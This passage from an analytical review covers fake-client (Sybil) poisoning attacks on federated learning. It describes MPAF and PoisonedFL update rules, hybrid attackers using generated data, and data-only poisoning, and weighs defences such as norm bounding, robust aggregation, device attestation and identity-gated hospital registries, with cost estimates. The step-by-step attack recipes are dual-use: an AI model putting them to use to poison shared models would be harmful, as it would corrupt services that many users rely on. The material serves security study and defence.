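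Using the models takes more storage and computation, because whoever makes a prediction has to store and run all 500. Cao and colleagues consider this practical, since the models can run in parallel and compression can shrink them. That may be true for a company's servers, but on a phone, 500 models of 4 megabytes each would take up 2 gigabytes, and every keyboard suggestion would require running all of them. Without an attack, voting is also less accurate than a single model, because each voting model has learned from only a few clients.

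A guarantee of this kind is possible in principle for a phone federation. If 0.01% of phones were compromised, about 90% of random groups of 1,000 phones would contain no compromised phones. But each group would have to train its model using only its own phones, which would have to take part in round after round. For privacy reasons, Gboard limits how often a phone can take part, so groups would have to be much larger, and far fewer of them would be free of compromised phones.

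Random groups also work less well when clients have very different data. If some clients hold only zeros and ones and others only twos and threes, a small group may have no examples of certain digits, and the guarantee can then change a lot from one random grouping to another. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by spreading clients with similar data across different groups. The server has each client train briefly and uses the resulting updates to estimate which clients are similar. In the paper's image tests, this method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

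However, this way of forming groups may weaken the guarantee. When groups are based on user IDs, an attacker who takes over a client cannot change which honest clients train together, so models trained only by honest clients stay the same. *CARVY-FL* forms groups using updates from all clients, so a malicious client could send a misleading first update, which might move honest clients into different groups and change even those models. Nakada and colleagues calculate their certified accuracy from groups formed when every client is honest, so it does not seem to account for this possibility.

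## Fake clients as a cheaper substitute

An attacker's share of a large federation stays small mainly because real devices are expensive. An attacker who can create fake clients avoids that expense, since a fake client can check in, download the model and send back an update like any phone. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many participants.

Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are cheap because an attacker can run many of them on one ordinary computer using free Android emulators, which imitate phones. The attacker controls each fake client completely and has no anti-malware software to get past. However, Cao and Gong give no prices, and they assume that the server accepts the fake clients.

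If the server does accept them in large numbers, sampling protects very little. When an attacker adds m fakes to N genuine clients, the fakes' share of the population is

$$q = \frac{m}{N+m}$$

Researchers usually state the ratio m/N instead. At a ratio of 10%, fakes make up 9.1% of all clients, so a random cohort of 1,000 contains about 91 fakes on average and usually between 73 and 109. Even with a cohort of 100, only about one round in 14,000 includes no fakes. Some fakes would almost certainly be selected in the late rounds that concerned Cao and Gong. The attacker would also see the shared model in almost every round, whereas someone with a few real phones rarely sees it.

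### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Most earlier attacks start from an honest update and distort it, which requires real data. Cao and Gong designed MPAF (Model Poisoning Attack based on Fake clients) for an attacker who has none and who doesn't know the server's learning rate or aggregation rule. The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with very low accuracy, for instance one with random parameters. Whenever the server selects a fake, the fake sends

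$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where λ is a large number, one million in most of their tests. This resembles model replacement, except that many clients send the update, round after round, and nobody has to work out the right boost factor.

Under plain averaging with equal weights, if fakes make up a share q of the cohort and the honest updates are small enough to ignore, the result is

$$w_{t+1} - w' \approx (1 - \eta\lambda q)(w_t - w')$$

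The model approaches the base model only if ηλq is between 0 and 2. With Cao and Gong's default settings for images (η = 0.01 and q = 9.1%), ηλq is about 909. The model therefore overshoots the base model and ends up about 900 times as far from it as before, then moves even further away in the next round. The model is useless whether it approaches the base model or overshoots it.

The trimmed mean discards such extreme values, but it also discards the same number of honest values from the other end. In the earlier example with five clients, this gave 0.97 instead of the honest average of 1.08. A bias that small does little harm in one round, but the biases add up if the attacker pushes in the same direction for hundreds of rounds.

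Cao and Gong tested this with 1,000 genuine clients, usually 100 fakes, and every client taking part in every round. Under plain averaging, ten fakes were enough to reduce the model to random guessing, whether they used MPAF or sent random noise. Under the trimmed mean, MPAF did more damage than random noise or an attempt to reverse the model's last change. On the Purchase shopping records, those two attacks lowered accuracy by at most four points with 100 fakes, while MPAF lowered it by 32 points with 100 fakes and 49 points with 250. MPAF had this effect even though the server knew how many fakes were in each round and the fakes were far from a majority.

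Clipping the updates before taking the trimmed mean helped only partly. On images of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. Tighter clipping reduced the attack's effect but also shrank the honest updates, so the model learned less.

Cao and Gong then varied the participation rate from 1% to 100% and found little difference in the attack's effect under the trimmed mean, which they take as evidence against the claim that sampling protects. Much of this result follows because sampling leaves the fake clients' share of participants unchanged on average. Cao and Gong also trained for longer at lower participation rates, going from 200 rounds at 100% to 20,000 at 1% on the image datasets, so the fake clients took part about 20,000 times in total at both rates.

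The attack succeeded even at the lowest rate. With 11 clients per round, about 35% of rounds would have contained no fake clients. Honest updates failed to repair the model over those thousands of rounds because fake clients kept returning.

### Keeping the push in one direction

Cao and Gong expected a fixed target to keep the attack consistent from round to round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found it only partly consistent. In a test on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, the direction in which MPAF pushed a parameter flipped from one round to the next for more than 35% of the parameters. This is probably because a parameter that overshoots its target gets pulled back.

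Their own attack, PoisonedFL, fixes the direction instead of the destination:

1. Before the attack, the attacker decides at random, for each parameter, whether to push it up or down. That choice never changes.
2. In each round, the attacker compares the last two versions of the shared model and subtracts an estimate of the fakes' own contribution. What remains shows roughly how much honest clients change each parameter.
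3. The fakes send updates with those relative sizes and the chosen directions. The length of each update is a multiple of the model's last change, eight times at first.
4. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If a statistical test finds no evidence that it has, the server is probably filtering out the updates, so the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%.

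The second step requires consecutive versions of the model, which are hard to collect with a few compromised phones but easy to collect with hundreds of fake clients. Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fakes, and the server picked 10% of all clients per round. Each cohort of 144 contained 24 fakes on average, and practically every cohort contained at least one.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR10, where random guessing gives 10%:

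| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Norm bounding | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 65.2% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 66.0% | 11.2% |
| FLCert | 62.1% | 38.4% | 10.0% |

The second row matters most for the argument from cost and sampling, because norm bounding is the simple defence that was supposed to be enough. It failed completely against both attacks because the attacker controlled so many clients. With 16.7% of clients, as in this experiment, an attacker can move the model by a total of up to about 333ηS over 2,000 rounds, compared with 0.2ηS for an attacker with 0.01% of clients.

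FLCert did no better, because its guarantee covers only a limited number of malicious clients, and an attacker who can create fake clients can exceed that number.

With a fake-client ratio of just 5%, Xie and colleagues defeated every defence they tried on CIFAR10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME, which both filter out suspicious updates. As with MPAF, varying the participation rate from 1% to 100% made almost no difference.

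A server can try to detect fake clients by flagging those whose updates always push the same parameters in the same direction, but the attacker avoids this by reversing about 8% of the directions at random in each round. The server would also have to recognise the same client over many rounds, which is difficult when phones take part anonymously.

### Giving fake clients realistic data

Before PoisonedFL, fake clients without data did poorly against Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that most resemble one another. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few genuine clients and uses their data to make many fake ones convincing. The attacker trains an image generator on the stolen data and gives the generated images to the fake clients. The attacker learns what honest updates look like by training on those images, then searches for the most harmful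 update that the server's rule would still accept.

They simulated 1,000 genuine clients and cohorts of 25, and compared attackers who all controlled 10% of the clients. The last three columns give the points of accuracy lost on CIFAR10:

| Attacker | Cost | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fakes | $112 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 1 compromised client, 110 fakes | $111 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
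| 5 compromised clients, 106 fakes | $500 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 compromised clients | $10,000 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

One compromised client made a large difference under Multi-Krum, even though it held only one aeroplane picture and none from three of the ten classes. The generator seems to be essential. When Mozaffari and colleagues gave the fakes copies of five compromised clients' data instead of using the generator, the loss under Multi-Krum fell from 47.8 points to 6.5, because the fakes' updates were too similar to show how much honest updates vary.

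The cost column is less convincing. These fakes are rented devices on which the attacker installs the target app, whereas Cao and Gong had free emulated phones in mind. The large cost gap comes from the assumption that only 1% of infected devices already run the app. If half of them did, 100 compromised clients would cost $200. Using fakes would then save $89, and few attackers would build a generator for that amount.

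They also found a weakness in norm bounding that any patient attacker can exploit. Honest updates get shorter as the model settles, but fake clients can keep sending updates as long as the limit allows. In their CIFAR10 run, the fake clients' updates were longer than the honest ones after about round 1,500. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 2 increased the loss caused by 112 fake clients to 58 points.

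On FEMNIST, the same share of fake clients lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 points under any of the rules. A stronger later attack, PoisonedFL, used a somewhat larger share and cut FEMNIST accuracy under norm bounding from 74% to below 5%.

Fake clients can also attack through data alone. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker cannot alter the training process, even on a fake client. To make a model read ones as sevens, a malicious client changes the pixels in 32 of its pictures of sevens so that ordinary training on them moves the model towards that mistake. The client then passes the altered pictures to five fake clients, which train on them normally. When clients' data differed most, the final models made the intended mistake on 92% of the targeted digits, 80% of the targeted clothing images and 64%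 of the targeted CIFAR10 images.

The attacker in that experiment controlled 80% of the federation, with 20 of the 50 genuine clients and 100 fake ones. Every client took part in every round, and even the smallest attacker that Zhu and colleagues tested controlled 20%, so the results don't show how client sampling would affect the attack.

Gboard's newer system should stop MPAF and PoisonedFL because Google's servers compute the updates. But a fake client could still upload poisoned data if the system accepted it as a phone.

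### Whether the server would accept them

According to Mozaffari and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake clients into applications such as Gboard and Siri, which have protections against fake accounts and botnets. On this view, a service that admits many fake accounts must first fix its identity checks, and a better aggregation rule cannot replace that fix.

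This advice seems right, and the experiments support it, since most aggregation rules failed once there were enough fake clients. It helps less for services with weak checks. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that applications built on third-party code may be vulnerable, as may a model trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts.

Google's attestation ought to stop a plain emulator. Cao and Gong count root access as an advantage of emulators, but it is one of the things attestation checks for. In stronger forms of attestation, a key in the phone's hardware also signs the result, and an emulator has no such key. An attacker would have to steal one from a real phone, or forward the server's challenge to a real phone and return its answer.

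It is unclear how often such tricks succeed, because nobody seems to have published the rate at which emulated phones pass attestation in a deployed federation. All four studies described so far simulated their fakes in a laboratory federation, where none had to pass attestation. No measurement supports either the claim that fakes are cheap or the reply that they cannot get in.

If attestation works and the server accepts only one client per physical device, each fake client needs its own phone. A fake client then costs the same $25 as any other phone the attacker might buy, so the assumption about the attacker's cost per client holds again.

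### How many identities an attack needs

If the server uses plain averaging, an attacker has little need for large numbers of fake clients. A malicious client can ruin the model if it is sampled once, and a few hundred dollars' worth of real phones will probably be enough to get one sampled. Fake clients matter when the server uses norm bounding or a robust aggregation rule, because the attacker then needs a substantial share of every cohort.

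In Cao and Gong's simulation, 100 fakes were enough for a 10% ratio of fake to honest clients, but the same ratio in a federation of ten million phones requires a million. The attacker can reduce this number by keeping the fakes available all day. If honest phones are available 22% of the time, as in LinkedIn's figures, 220,000 constantly available fakes give the same ratio among available clients.

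| Genuine clients | Fakes for a 10% ratio | Cost if each needs a $25 phone | Fakes if honest phones are available 22% of the time | Cost if each needs a $25 phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $25,000 | 220 | $5,500 |
| 830,000 (Gboard, Portuguese in Portugal) | 83,000 | $2.1 million | 18,000 | $460,000 |
| 10 million | 1 million | $25 million | 220,000 | $5.5 million |
| 1 billion | 100 million | $2.5 billion | 22 million | $550 million |

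If the attacker can use software instead of phones, computing power costs little. The server would select about 91 of a million fake clients for a cohort of 1,000, and an MPAF update takes one subtraction and one multiplication per parameter. The other fakes only have to check in occasionally. The main expense is getting the fakes accepted, and that cost depends on the service. If an accepted identity cost ten cents, a million would cost $100,000. If each one needed its own attested phone, the cost would be back to $25 million.

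A million new clients in a federation of ten million would also be conspicuous. The attacker could add them slowly, but that would give the operator more time to notice, and a single improvement in the checks might remove them all.

The attacker may not need a ratio of 10%. PoisonedFL defeated norm bounding with 5%, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues found losses of less than a point in most settings with 1% of clients compromised. Their tests predate PoisonedFL, so the true threshold could be lower. A 1% ratio would still require 100,000 accepted identities in a federation of ten million, but only 100 in a federation of 10,000. Small services with open registration are therefore much more exposed than Gboard.

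### Checking the identity of institutions

Identity checks are easier when the clients are institutions, because public authorities already license hospitals and banks. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested such a check in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, authorises each hospital, and a shared registry accepts updates only from authorised hospitals.

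Ten simulated hospitals, each holding part of one hospital system's records, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. All ten took part in every round. From round 10, between two and 15 fake clients also tried to join, which would make them up to 60% of the participants. The model's score was the probability that it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

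Without the gate, plain averaging fell to 0.57 with five fakes. The median held up against five but dropped to 0.50 with ten, when half the participants were fake. With the gate, the model stayed at about 0.87 however many fakes tried to join. The registry rejected all 15,785 of their submissions during training. Since the fakes had no authorisation, any working implementation would have rejected them, so this result is mainly a test of the software.

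The gate does not stop a genuine hospital from turning malicious. When the largest hospital trained on reversed labels, the average score over three runs fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Two of the runs were barely affected, but the third fell to 0.48. When the two largest hospitals did it, the average fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Plain averaging gives large hospitals more weight, so these attackers had more influence than their number suggests. Replacing plain averaging with the median, while keeping the gate, raised the score to 0.89 in both cases. Because the gate kept fakes from becoming a majority, the median could limit the effect of one or two malicious hospitals out of ten.

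Tertulino and colleagues put the registry on a blockchain so that every member can check who was admitted. Ordinary digital certificates would exclude fakes just as well if the hospitals trust whoever runs the server. Either way, an attacker who can deceive or bribe the licensing board can still enrol hospitals that don't exist.
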